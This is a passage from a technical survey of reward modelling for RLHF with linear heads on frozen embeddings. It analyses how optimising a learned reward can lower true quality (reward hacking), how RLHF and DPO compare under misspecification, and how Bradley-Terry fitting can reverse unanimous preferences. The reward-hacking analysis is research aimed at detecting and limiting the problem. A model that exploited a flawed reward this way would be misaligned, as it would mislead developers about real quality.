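Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique optimum. Any other policy π falls short of the optimal value by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*).

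With a linear reward, the optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x,y)/β)

The log-odds of y over y' differ from their value under the reference policy by θ · z/β. Two responses with the same embedding therefore keep their relative probabilities however long training lasts. Linearity also limits which policies are possible. In the length example, the squared probability of the paragraph divided by the product of the other two probabilities is 4.51 under the reference policy and stays at 4.51 for every θ and β, so no linear reward on length can make the optimal policy write the paragraph more than 51.5% of the time.

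Real training only approximates this formula. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that sampling from it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, describe the idea that training reaches this policy as a simplifying assumption. The formula is still useful for working out where training leads as the penalty weakens.

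### When a higher learned reward lowers the true reward

As β shrinks, 1/β grows and the policy depends more on the learned reward r. Differentiating the logarithm of the optimal policy with respect to 1/β gives r(x,y) − E[r], where the average is over the policy's own responses. Let R be the true reward. For a fixed prompt, its expected value therefore changes at the rate

d E[R] / d(1/β) = E[R · (r − E[r])] = Cov(R, r)

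This is a special case of a formula Khalaf and colleagues derive for any family of policies with one adjustable parameter. With many prompts, the rate is the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts. For a linear reward it equals θ · Cov(R, φ), so each feature contributes its weight times its covariance with true quality among the responses the current policy generates.

If we replace R with r, the rate becomes the variance of r, which is never negative. The expected learned reward therefore never falls as β shrinks, so a rise in learned reward during training is not evidence that the responses are improving.

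In the length example, the covariance is θ · P(paragraph) · (1 − average length). It is positive while the average length is below 1 and negative above that. The expected true reward is the probability of the paragraph.

| 1/β | One-word reply | Paragraph (= true reward) | Essay | Learned reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
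| 2.73 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.17 | −0.15 |
| 5.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.44 | −0.12 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.515 when 1/β is 2.73. When 1/β reaches 5.45, the policy is the mirror image of the reference policy, and the true reward is back to 0.19. At 5.8 the true reward is 0.15, and it keeps falling towards zero.

The covariance equals half the average of (R(y) − R(y'))(r(y) − r(y')) over pairs of responses drawn from the current policy. It is positive when the higher-scoring response in a pair tends to be the better one, with wider gaps counting for more. The head's accuracy therefore matters on the current policy's responses. In the example, this accuracy falls from 98.8% under the reference policy to 50% at the peak and 11% when 1/β is 4, although θ never changes.

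Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, explains the decline by grouping responses by true quality. Optimisation multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, so the change in a group's total probability depends on the group's average multiplier. A few members with extreme scores can dominate that average. At 1/β = 5.45, the paragraph's multiplier is 80. The one-word reply and the essay both have a true reward of zero, and their group's average multiplier is also 80. The one-word reply's multiplier is only 1, so nearly all of that average comes from the essay, which makes up one part in 81 of the group.

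The true reward can fall from the first step of optimisation. Gopalan and colleagues describe three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, a reference policy that picks each a third of the time, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. In a linear reward version of their example, the responses have feature values of 1, −1 and 0. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the learned weight θ is close to 1, and the best response gets the lowest score. The covariance between the learned and true rewards is about −1/3 at the start, so optimisation immediately lowers the true reward, even with unlimited data and a reference policy that covers every response equally.

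As 1/β grows, the expected true reward can change direction more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it does so at most once for any bounded true reward. Adding a fourth response to the length example, with length 3, true reward 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, hardly affects θ, but the expected true reward then rises to about 0.515, falls to about 0.08, and climbs towards 1. A single change of direction is guaranteed if the true reward has only one peak when the responses are ordered by learned score, as in the original example. In general, a developer who sees quality fall can't conclude that it would have kept falling, or that an earlier rise would have continued.

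The true reward also depends on how a developer optimises the learned reward. Best-of-n sampling, one of the methods that Khalaf and colleagues study, draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In the length example, it returns the paragraph with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.80ⁿ, which peaks at about 0.82 when n is 14 or 15. The KL-penalised policy reaches at most 0.515. Best-of-n does better because most batches of 15 contain a paragraph and few contain an essay. But with about 165 draws, the true reward falls back to 0.19.

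### Collecting comparisons where the policy will go

The learned reward's error is small where the reference policy puts its probability and large elsewhere. In the length example, the standard deviation of the error is 0.18 under the reference policy and 0.72 under the policy at 1/β = 5.45. Dandapanthula and colleagues turn this into a bound. In the notation used here, the loss in the KL-penalised objective is at most

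(1/2β) · C · Var(R − r)

The variance is over the responses that people label. C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under an optimised policy to its probability among the labelled responses, taken over the policies optimised for r, for R and for every mixture of the two. If the labelled responses come from the reference policy, C is 80 in the example at 1/β = 5.45, because the essay's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.80.

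They also analyse a case with one good output and K bad ones, which together have probability ε under the base model. The proxy reward overrates every bad output, and labelling an output corrects only that output's error. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, their theorem implies that about 187,000 labels on the base model's outputs can still leave enough errors for a strongly optimised policy to exploit. About 20,000 labels are enough if the outputs come from what they call the envelope, a distribution that gives more weight to outputs that some plausible corrected reward would favour. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, corrections based on envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but those based on the base model's samples did not.

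Better-placed labels help less when a linear reward is misspecified, because every response shares θ and a new label can't correct one response in isolation. Suppose a developer trains the length policy to 1/β = 5.45 and then collects fresh comparisons from it, as in iterated RLHF. Nearly all the informative pairs now compare the paragraph with the essay, and refitting on them alone gives θ ≈ −0.80. The new reward correctly ranks the essay below the paragraph, but it wrongly ranks one-word replies above the paragraph. Fresh comparisons from the policy at the peak would give θ = 0, from which the developer could at least infer that changing the length further would not help.

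### How far a small error can grow

Even when the true reward is nearly linear, a linear reward model can badly mislead a policy if the comparisons cover the features poorly. Suppose three responses a, b and c have feature values 0, 0.01 and 1 and true rewards 0, 0.01 and −1. A linear reward with θ = −1 comes within 0.02 of all three true rewards. But if people only compare a with b, maximum likelihood gives θ = 1 and ranks c first. A policy that chooses c gets 1.01 less true reward than one that chooses b, and the fitted reward gap between a and c is off by 2.

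The factor of 100 comes from the coverage measure for choosing pairs, zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z. In a least-squares fit, if the true score gaps on the training pairs differ from linear ones by at most ε, then the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the resulting error in another gap to

ε · √(zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z)

For the gap between a and c, z = 1 and Σ_D = 0.0001, so the amplification is 1/√0.0001 = 100. A D-optimal design keeps zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z at or below d, which limits the amplification to √d. For a 4,096-dimensional embedding, that limit is still 64.

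Much of the theory on this problem concerns linear bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses an action, sees a noisy reward for it, and assumes that average rewards are linear in known features. These learners have an easier task than a reward model, since they see rewards directly and choose what to try. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) shows that, with a nearly optimal design, a uniform error of ε in the features adds at most 2ε√d to the error of the estimate. Its bound on regret, the total reward lost over n rounds compared with always taking the best action, is of order

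√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n

where k is the number of actions. The first term, spread over the rounds, shrinks as n grows. The second does not, so the learner may go on losing about ε√d per round, up to a logarithm. According to *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023), an error of this order is the best that an algorithm can achieve with a number of samples polynomial in d.

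These are worst cases. With a least-squares fit, the squared error caused by misspecification averages at most ε² over the training pairs, so the fit can't amplify the error on all of them at once. The error is therefore about ε for a policy whose responses stay similar to those compared in training, which is another reason to use a KL penalty. If a policy only picks the top response, even an amplified error does no harm when that response leads by more than the error.

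*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) shows that standard algorithms keep their usual regret, of order d√T over T rounds, when deviations from linearity are small enough. But any algorithm with the best possible regret on perfectly linear problems must lose a fixed amount per round on some problem where only one action's reward departs from linearity. A learner that ignores the features and estimates each of N actions separately avoids this, with regret of order √(NT). That works for 20 actions, but not for language model responses, which are far too numerous to try one by one.

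### RLHF and DPO under misspecification

DPO avoids a separate reward model by running the closed-form solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses. Rafailov and colleagues therefore replace the reward with β log(π/π_ref) and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy has its own limits, so removing a misspecified reward model may not be an improvement.

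*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF and DPO for linear rewards with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. It measures how much true reward each policy loses, leaving out the KL penalty, so both methods lose some reward because they were trained with that penalty. When the true reward is linear, the statistical part of the loss is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, up to logarithms and coverage terms.

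They then let the true reward differ from the closest linear reward by up to ε_app on any response. RLHF's bound gains a term of 2ε_app, which more data can't reduce. DPO's bound gains the smaller of 2ε_app and a multiple of β · KL, where KL is the divergence between the best log-linear policy and the true optimum. They conclude that if this divergence stays bounded and β is of order 1/√n, both remaining DPO terms vanish as n grows.

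Neither extra term is as reassuring as it looks. Using the 2ε_app term in effect assumes that RLHF finds the linear reward with the smallest maximum error, but maximum likelihood finds the one closest in cross-entropy on the compared pairs. With a, b and c above, ε_app is at most 0.02, but the loss is 1.01. For DPO, the divergence may grow without bound as β goes to zero. In the length example, suppose the policy too can adjust the probabilities only according to length. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy always writes the paragraph, while the best policy of this restricted kind does so 51.5% of the time. By the identity for the KL-penalised objective, β · KL then tends to 0.485 instead of zero.

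*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty in its measure of performance and assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the comparison depends on what each model can represent.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the optimal policy? | Which method does better |
|---|---|---|
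| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; if one can express more, either may win |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF finds the best policy within those limits because it optimises the correct reward. DPO finds the policy whose implied reward best fits the comparisons, which can be a different policy. When only the reward model is limited, DPO avoids the problem because it does not use that model.

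Using a linear head on a frozen backbone to train every weight of a large policy seems to belong in the third row. If the policy is also log-linear in the same features, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. In the length example, DPO's implied reward is a multiple of length plus a constant, so it fits the same 0.80 and leads to the same policy. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, can beat both methods in this situation.

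The case in the second row may be more common than it appears, because a policy has to represent a harder function than a reward model does. A reward model scores a finished response, while a language model chooses one token at a time. Its optimal probabilities for each token therefore depend on the rewards of the possible continuations and on how likely the reference policy is to produce them. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes a policy more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size.

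They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. To weaken the reward model, they froze everything except a linear head and the last block. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks. RLHF did better than DPO with the true reward and a weak policy, and worse with a weak reward model and a full policy. RLHF also did worse when both were weakened, which they attributed to the reward model being more limited than the policy. The results support the direction of the predicted effects, but the weak reward model was not linear in fixed features, since training its last block could still change the features.

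With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even if both models can represent the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of the reward's d weights are nonzero. A reward model can use this sparsity to reach a squared error of order √(k log d / n) from n comparisons. DPO can't, because its target includes the value of likely continuations, which makes it dense, and its error is at least of order d/n. Since d/n shrinks faster, these bounds separate the two methods only for moderate n. With d = 4,096 and k = 100, ignoring constants, the separation disappears at about 20,000 comparisons. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward modelling was more accurate than DPO's implied reward when data were scarce.

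### Why an accurate reward can train slowly

The speed of training depends on how widely the learned reward varies across the policy's own responses to a prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward, learned or true, by a given amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the learned reward under the initial policy, averaged over prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

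For a linear reward, the variance for one prompt is

Var(θ · φ) = θᵀ Cov(φ) θ

where Cov(φ) is the covariance matrix of the embeddings of the policy's responses to that prompt. A simple policy shows why this matters. Let π(y|x) be proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(ψ · φ(x,y)), where training adjusts ψ. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to ψ is Cov(φ)θ. If the policy's responses hardly differ along θ, this gradient is close to zero and training barely moves, even if θ ranks every response correctly.

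An accurate reward model can still be slow to raise the true reward, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at this than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to give a very high score to one good response that the policy already produces fairly often. They also prove that the best reward model for one initial policy can be a poor one for another. The linear case shows why, since changing the policy changes Cov(φ) but not θ.

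To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models, all normalised to the same scale, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. One of the reward models kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved its scores closer together, so it had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.26 for ArmoRM. It raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Learned reward models could raise the true reward faster than ArmoRM during the first couple of epochs, even though one of them, with a variance of 0.63, ranked only 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly.

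Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With only six models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. Accuracy also helped more in longer training. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

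Reward variances are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of θ. Doubling θ quadruples the variance but otherwise has the same effect as halving β, which is why the experiments normalised the rewards. However, normalising a linear reward across a whole dataset can shrink the differences between responses to the same prompt, which are the only differences that policy training can use. This happens when much of the overall spread comes from the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared.

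## Fitting one linear reward to people who disagree

So far, we have assumed that annotators share one true reward and disagree only because their choices are noisy. But people often want different things from a language model. Fitting a single θ to their pooled comparisons combines their differing preferences into one reward, much as an election combines votes into one result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers ways to test whether the outcome is reasonable.

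### When every response has its own score

It helps to start without the linear restriction. Suppose that training can give each response to a prompt any score it likes, and that annotators make unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn responses. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

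where P(y beats z) is the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and a response ties with itself. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and the function is the same for every response. So a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) states the result for RLHF, where the choice depends on who the annotator is but the reward model does not receive that information.

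If everyone prefers y to y', then y has a higher Borda score than y'. Anyone who prefers y' to some third response also prefers y to it, so y wins at least as often as y' against every other response, and y also wins every comparison with y'.

Bradley-Terry training doesn't always follow the majority. Suppose three annotators rank three responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. A response's Borda score is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over the other two responses. The scores are 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c, so Bradley-Terry training ranks b first, although three of the five annotators prefer a.

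The outcome also depends on which alternatives are in the data. In this example, c could be a slightly worse paraphrase of b. Without c, response a beats b three votes to two, but adding c moves b ahead of a. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many such near-duplicates. They describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives less weight to responses in crowded parts of the embedding space.

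### A weight vector for each annotator

Ge and colleagues restore the linear restriction in a model they call linear social choice. Each annotator i has a weight vector θᵢ and ranks responses by θᵢ · φ, where the features φ are the same for all annotators. Training uses only the rankings and has to return a single θ.

The learned reward can be judged by two axioms from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers y to y', the learned reward ranks y above y'. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority of annotators on every pair, the learned reward produces that ranking.

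The second axiom needs an exception, because a linear reward can't produce most rankings of a large set of responses. In one of the paper's examples, six responses lie at distance 1 from the origin along the positive and negative directions of three axes, and a seventh lies at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Each of three annotators ranks a different response first and the seventh second, so a majority prefers the seventh to every other response. But its embedding is a weighted average of the others, so no linear reward can rank it first, and the axiom doesn't apply in such cases.

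A linear reward can always satisfy Pareto optimality, because any annotator's own θᵢ does, and so does any weighted average of the θᵢ. If θᵢ · z is positive for everyone, its average is positive too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that such an average is also a linear reward on the same features, and cites a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi as a reason to want one. The theorem shows that if a social preference obeys the axioms of expected utility and is indifferent whenever everyone is, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But a developer who has only pooled comparisons doesn't know the individual θᵢ, so they can't average them directly.

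Ge and colleagues prove that minimising a convex loss can violate both axioms. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss, the hinge loss and nearly every other convex loss a developer might use. It holds even when every annotator ranks all the responses, so collecting more labels for the same responses would not help.

### A unanimous preference that training reverses

Their counterexample uses three responses with feature vectors a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). The first feature could measure length, for example, and the second accuracy. Two thirds of the annotators rank the responses a, b, c, and the other third rank them c, b, a.

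A linear reward with two features can produce any score gaps between three points that don't lie on a line, so training can reach the same gaps here as in the unrestricted case. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when a scores 0.47 above b and b scores 0.47 above c. Since a and b differ only in length, the weight on length must be 0.47. That weight also accounts for the whole gap between b and c, so the weight on accuracy is zero.

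We now add a near-copy of each response, slightly shorter than the original. The copy of c is also slightly more accurate. If the copies were identical to the originals, each comparison between different responses would appear four times, and the best θ would stay the same. The small differences change the best θ only slightly, to about (0.42, 0.09).

| Response | Features | Rank for two thirds | Rank for one third | Learned score |
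|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| a' | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.51 |
| b' | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| c' | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The annotators are unanimous on only one pair, preferring c' to c, but the learned reward ranks c higher. It matches the majority on the other 14 pairs. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because a linear reward could have reproduced the majority's ranking exactly.

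The published proof incorrectly gives the majority's weights as (1, 1), which would put c' below c because −0.1 + 0.05 is negative. Nasipuri and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the proof uses an incorrect value of θ and that a different value repairs it. For example, weights of (0.5, 2) produce the majority ranking in the table. The minority's weights, (−1, 0), are correct as published, and the theorem still holds.

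With these corrected weights, the majority cares four times as much about accuracy as about length, and the minority only wants shorter answers. Averaging the weights in proportion to group size gives (0, 1.33), which rewards only accuracy and ranks c' above c, as both groups do. Training instead produces a reward that depends mostly on length.

The learned gap between c and c' is about 0.04, but policy training can magnify it. With β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the best policy multiplies the odds of c over c' by nearly seven. The error also affects responses that are less alike. A new response at (−1, 0.5) differs from c in the same direction as c' does, but by ten times as much. Every annotator would prefer it to c, but the learned reward scores it 0.38 lower.

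### Long and frequent differences count for more

The fit fails partly because a ranking shows which response someone prefers but not how strongly. Responses a and b differ only in length, and the majority always ranks a above b even though it cares little about length. Training can't distinguish a weak preference that people always express from a strong one.

Hollender and Kraiczy isolate a second cause with an example that has only one annotator, and so no disagreement. The annotator has weights (0.1, 1) and scores the responses a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01) at 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so the ranking is a, c, b. In the example, θ must have length 1.

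Two of the three comparisons involve a. Their feature differences have length about 1 and point almost entirely along the first feature, while the difference between b and c has length 0.014. Changing θ therefore has a large effect on the loss for the first two pairs and almost none on the loss for the third. The best θ is about (1, 0.004), which ranks b above c even though the annotator prefers c.

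This failure would disappear if θ could be any length, because multiplying the annotator's own weights by a large number would rank all three pairs correctly and push the loss towards zero. Hollender and Kraiczy liken a limit on the length of θ to a budget. Long comparisons, and those that point in a common direction, have more influence over how training allocates it.

Disagreement among annotators has the same effect, because it keeps the best θ from growing without limit. In the six-response example, the difference between the embeddings of c and c' is short and points in an uncommon direction. Reversing the sign of their small reward gap would lower the loss on that pair by only 0.04, and the required change to θ would raise the loss on other pairs by more.

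When annotators agree about at least some directions, a learned θ respects every unanimous preference exactly when θ is a sum of the annotators' weight vectors with nonnegative coefficients. The vector (0.42, 0.09) is not such a sum of (0.5, 2) and (−1, 0), because any such sum with a second weight of 0.09 has a first weight of at most about 0.02.

The failure also requires enough comparisons relative to the number of features. Hollender and Kraiczy note that for three responses in two dimensions that don't lie on a line, any finite minimiser of the Bradley-Terry loss respects unanimity when the comparisons are complete. The linear reward can then reproduce the unrestricted scores, which follow the Borda ranking. The same reasoning extends to many prompts as long as their feature differences are linearly independent. Otherwise, the weights can't fit each prompt independently, and reversals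 can occur.

### Rules based on majorities

One possible fix is to train on majority preferences instead of individual votes. The loss then has one term per pair, which favors the response that most annotators prefer. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments already reduce their data to majority labels before fitting the reward.

Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency. If some θ agrees with every majority, scaling it up drives the loss towards its lowest possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one majority pair wrong, which keeps the Bradley-Terry loss at log 2 or more.

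But they also prove that no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality if it must return a linear reward, whatever loss it minimises. The proof uses nine responses in four dimensions. Eight are the positive and negative unit vectors along the axes, and the ninth, c*, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). A majority of five annotators prefers c* to each of the others, but no linear reward can put c* first, so the rule has to rank some other response above it.

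Whichever response that is, Ge and colleagues construct five annotators' rankings that have the same majority preferences but in which all five prefer c* to it. For example, if the rule puts the response at (1, 0, 0, 0) above c*, they choose rankings in which nobody ranks that response first and everybody ranks c* second. The rule still puts that response above c* because it doesn't distinguish 3–2 votes from 5–0 votes.

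A rule that satisfies both axioms must therefore take into account which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues propose one called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some θ could place there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. Without the requirement about unanimous preferences, the rule would depend only on majority preferences and could not satisfy both axioms.

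The rule also ranks a response first whenever a majority of annotators do, and moving the winning response up in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose.

The drawback of this method is that two groups of annotators can each produce the same overall ranking but a different one when pooled. Ge and colleagues also considered a version of the Kemeny rule that chooses the attainable ranking with the fewest disagreements with the annotators' pairwise choices. This version avoids the pooling problem but violates Pareto optimality. The ordinary Kemeny rule, which can return any ranking, satisfies Pareto optimality.

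Leximax Copeland is also awkward to use for training. With 2,000 responses, it may have to solve about two million linear programs. It requires the majority preference for each pair of responses and whether everyone agrees. This is less than complete rankings, but people usually judge only a few pairs each. The axioms also constrain only how the responses in the dataset are ranked, so they don't determine how θ ranks new ones.

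### More flexible rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing the linear reward with a richer function of the same frozen embedding does not ensure that the reward respects unanimity if the developer fixes the function's complexity in advance.

Their construction has two features, and each annotator cares about only one of them. Call the features helpfulness and harmlessness, and let two thirds of the votes go by helpfulness and one third by harmlessness. In the linear case, four responses are enough:

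(0, 0), (0.001, 0.001), (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75)

The second response is more helpful and more harmless than the first, so everyone prefers it. The voters disagree about every other pair. With Bradley-Terry training, the scores that best fit those disagreements are about 0.52 for the third response and 0.88 for the fourth, with the first two close to zero. Helpfulness alone can't produce these scores, because it would put the fourth response only 24% above the third. Fitting them requires weights close to −1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the learned reward penalises both qualities and ranks the second response below the first.

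For polynomials of degree k, Hollender and Kraiczy place more responses in the same plane, k(k + 1) + 2 in total, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They position the responses so that the same reward, the negative of the sum of the two features, fits the disputed pairs as well as any scores could. They also use enough responses that no other polynomial of degree k fits those pairs equally well. The best-fitting polynomial is therefore still this reward, which reverses the unanimous pair, so both axioms fail.

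They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of k ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), for any fixed k of at least 2 and a suitable limit on the size of the weights. Here they show only that Pareto optimality can fail, using a construction in which the number of responses grows roughly as k³.

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers with a fixed architecture. The proofs of all these results first fix the complexity of the reward and then construct responses on which it fails. This order matters because, for a given dataset, a flexible enough reward can still give every response the score it would have in the unrestricted case, as long as no two responses share an embedding.

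### Changing the comparisons

If the trouble comes from long and common feature differences, a developer could try to balance them. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which feature differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. They prove that a linear reward trained on this dataset with the Bradley-Terry loss satisfies Pareto optimality if at least two annotators have different directions. When all annotators prefer one response to another, the reward ranks that response higher, even if nobody compared the pair.

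The proof relies on a symmetry of balanced data, which makes an annotator's share of the loss depend only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weight vector. The share falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose θ reverses a unanimous preference with feature difference z. Every annotator's weight vector then has a positive inner product with z, while θ has a negative one. Some rotation of θ towards z therefore reduces its angle to every annotator's weight vector. This lowers every annotator's share of the loss, so the original θ can't have been optimal.

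Both conditions on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can fail again if the directions remain uniform but the lengths vary with direction so that the vectors trace an ellipse instead of a circle, even a nearly circular one. Their example uses only two groups of annotators, of almost equal size and with almost opposite weights. Random variation in length does not cause this failure if it stays within limits and is independent of direction and annotator.

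Balanced data doesn't restore pairwise majority consistency. Suppose slightly more than half the annotators have weights (1, 0) and the rest have (0, 1). The axiom requires a reward that follows the first group exactly, but if a few people changed sides, it would require one that follows the second group exactly. The fitted θ moves gradually with the size of the groups, so near an even split it points roughly halfway between their weights. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here, and it's hard to see why a 51% majority should have complete control over the reward.

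A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. Making the directions uniform is much harder, because feature differences between real texts probably occupy only a small part of a 4,096-dimensional space, and the developer might need to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones. The embedding's coordinates are also partly arbitrary, so directions that are uniform in one version of the embedding can be uneven in an equivalent one. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether an embedding space has a natural standard of balance and how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.

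### A correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the features and comparisons as they are and relax the reward instead. They give each response c in the dataset its own correction, s(c):

r(c) = θ · φ(c) + s(c)

A linear program then finds the smallest total correction for which every unanimous preference and every majority preference holds by a small margin. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method first drops enough of them to break it, without dropping any unanimous ones. Suitable corrections always exist, so the corrected reward satisfies both axioms on any dataset. By contrast, Leximax Copeland may return nothing if annotators' preferences aren't linear in the features, because there may be no θ that respects all the unanimous pairs.

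A new response has no correction, however, so a deployed reward model can use only θ · φ. The θ from this program may be poor by itself, since the corrections can compensate for its errors. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that grows with how far θ alone falls short of the margin on each pair.

This method produced the close fit mentioned earlier, on five-person rankings from an experiment in AI-assisted deliberation. The 16.12% reduction in violations that Nasipuri and colleagues report is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, from 17.51% with linear Bradley-Terry to 1.39% with their method. The share of unanimous preferences that were reversed fell from 2.24% to 0.44%.

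These figures are for the comparisons used for fitting, and 768 features are enough to fit nearly any labels on a dataset of this size. When Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the embeddings to 500 features, reversals rose to 13.31% for their method and 20.50% for Bradley-Terry. Their method still reversed fewer preferences overall, but Bradley-Terry reversed fewer of the unanimous ones, 3.34% compared with 5.07%. The same was true with 150, 200 and 250 features on the same number of questions.

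The baseline was also unusual because Nasipuri and colleagues restricted each Bradley-Terry weight to between −1 and 1 and stopped training after at most 100 iterations. Hollender and Kraiczy's budget argument implies that a cap on the weights can itself cause reversals, so a standard Bradley-Terry head without the cap might have done better.

### How often reversals happen in practice

One objection to Pareto optimality is that it applies only to unanimous preferences, which large groups almost never have. If each annotator independently has a 95% chance of preferring y to y', the chance that all of them prefer y is 77% for five annotators but only 0.6% for 100.

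Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely. They argue that the axiom still matters because unanimity is the strongest possible signal of consensus, and because every standard voting rule satisfies the axiom when the rule can return any ranking. The six-response example partly supports them. If one annotator in a thousand preferred c to c', the axiom would no longer apply, but the learned θ would barely change and would still be wrong for nearly everyone.

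Hollender and Kraiczy give a different reply, which treats principles instead of people as the voters. Some developers ask human or AI judges to compare responses according to a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. There may then be only three voters, and they can easily agree. A violation means that one response is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another but gets a lower reward. This interpretation fits training data with separate comparisons for each principle, but fits less well when annotators only pick the response they prefer overall.

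*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) measured how often principles agree in two preference datasets. For 80–85% of response pairs, the principles either agreed on the better response or were indifferent, and they conflicted on the rest. Fine-tuned reward models went against the principles' consensus about as often as human annotators did. The models may have learned these reversals from their labels, rather than from pooling conflicting votes. The study also did not isolate the effect of a linear head on a frozen embedding.

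The deliberation data are closer to the theorems' setting because the reward is linear, the features are fixed and several people judge each pair. The reported percentages imply that all five people agreed on about a quarter of the pairs. With all 768 features, Bradley-Terry training reversed about one in 45 of these shared preferences. When Nasipuri and colleagues used 100 questions and compressed the embeddings to 25 features, the training reversed about one in seven.

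Some of these reversals may have been unavoidable. In Ge and colleagues' model, a linear reward can always satisfy every unanimous preference because each annotator's preferences are linear. Real people's preferences may not be linear in a sentence embedding, in which case there may be no θ that satisfies every preference they share. With 768 features, however, the other method's weights removed about four fifths of the reversals, so most of them were avoidable.

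## What experiments show about frozen features

The deliberation data included too few comparisons to show whether people's preferences are linear in an embedding. A better test needs many more comparisons than features, and it should measure accuracy on held-out pairs. The ideal experiment would use one backbone and one set of human comparisons to fit three reward models: a linear head on frozen features, a small neural network on the same features, and a model whose backbone is also trained. No published experiment seems to include all three, but several approximate part of this comparison.

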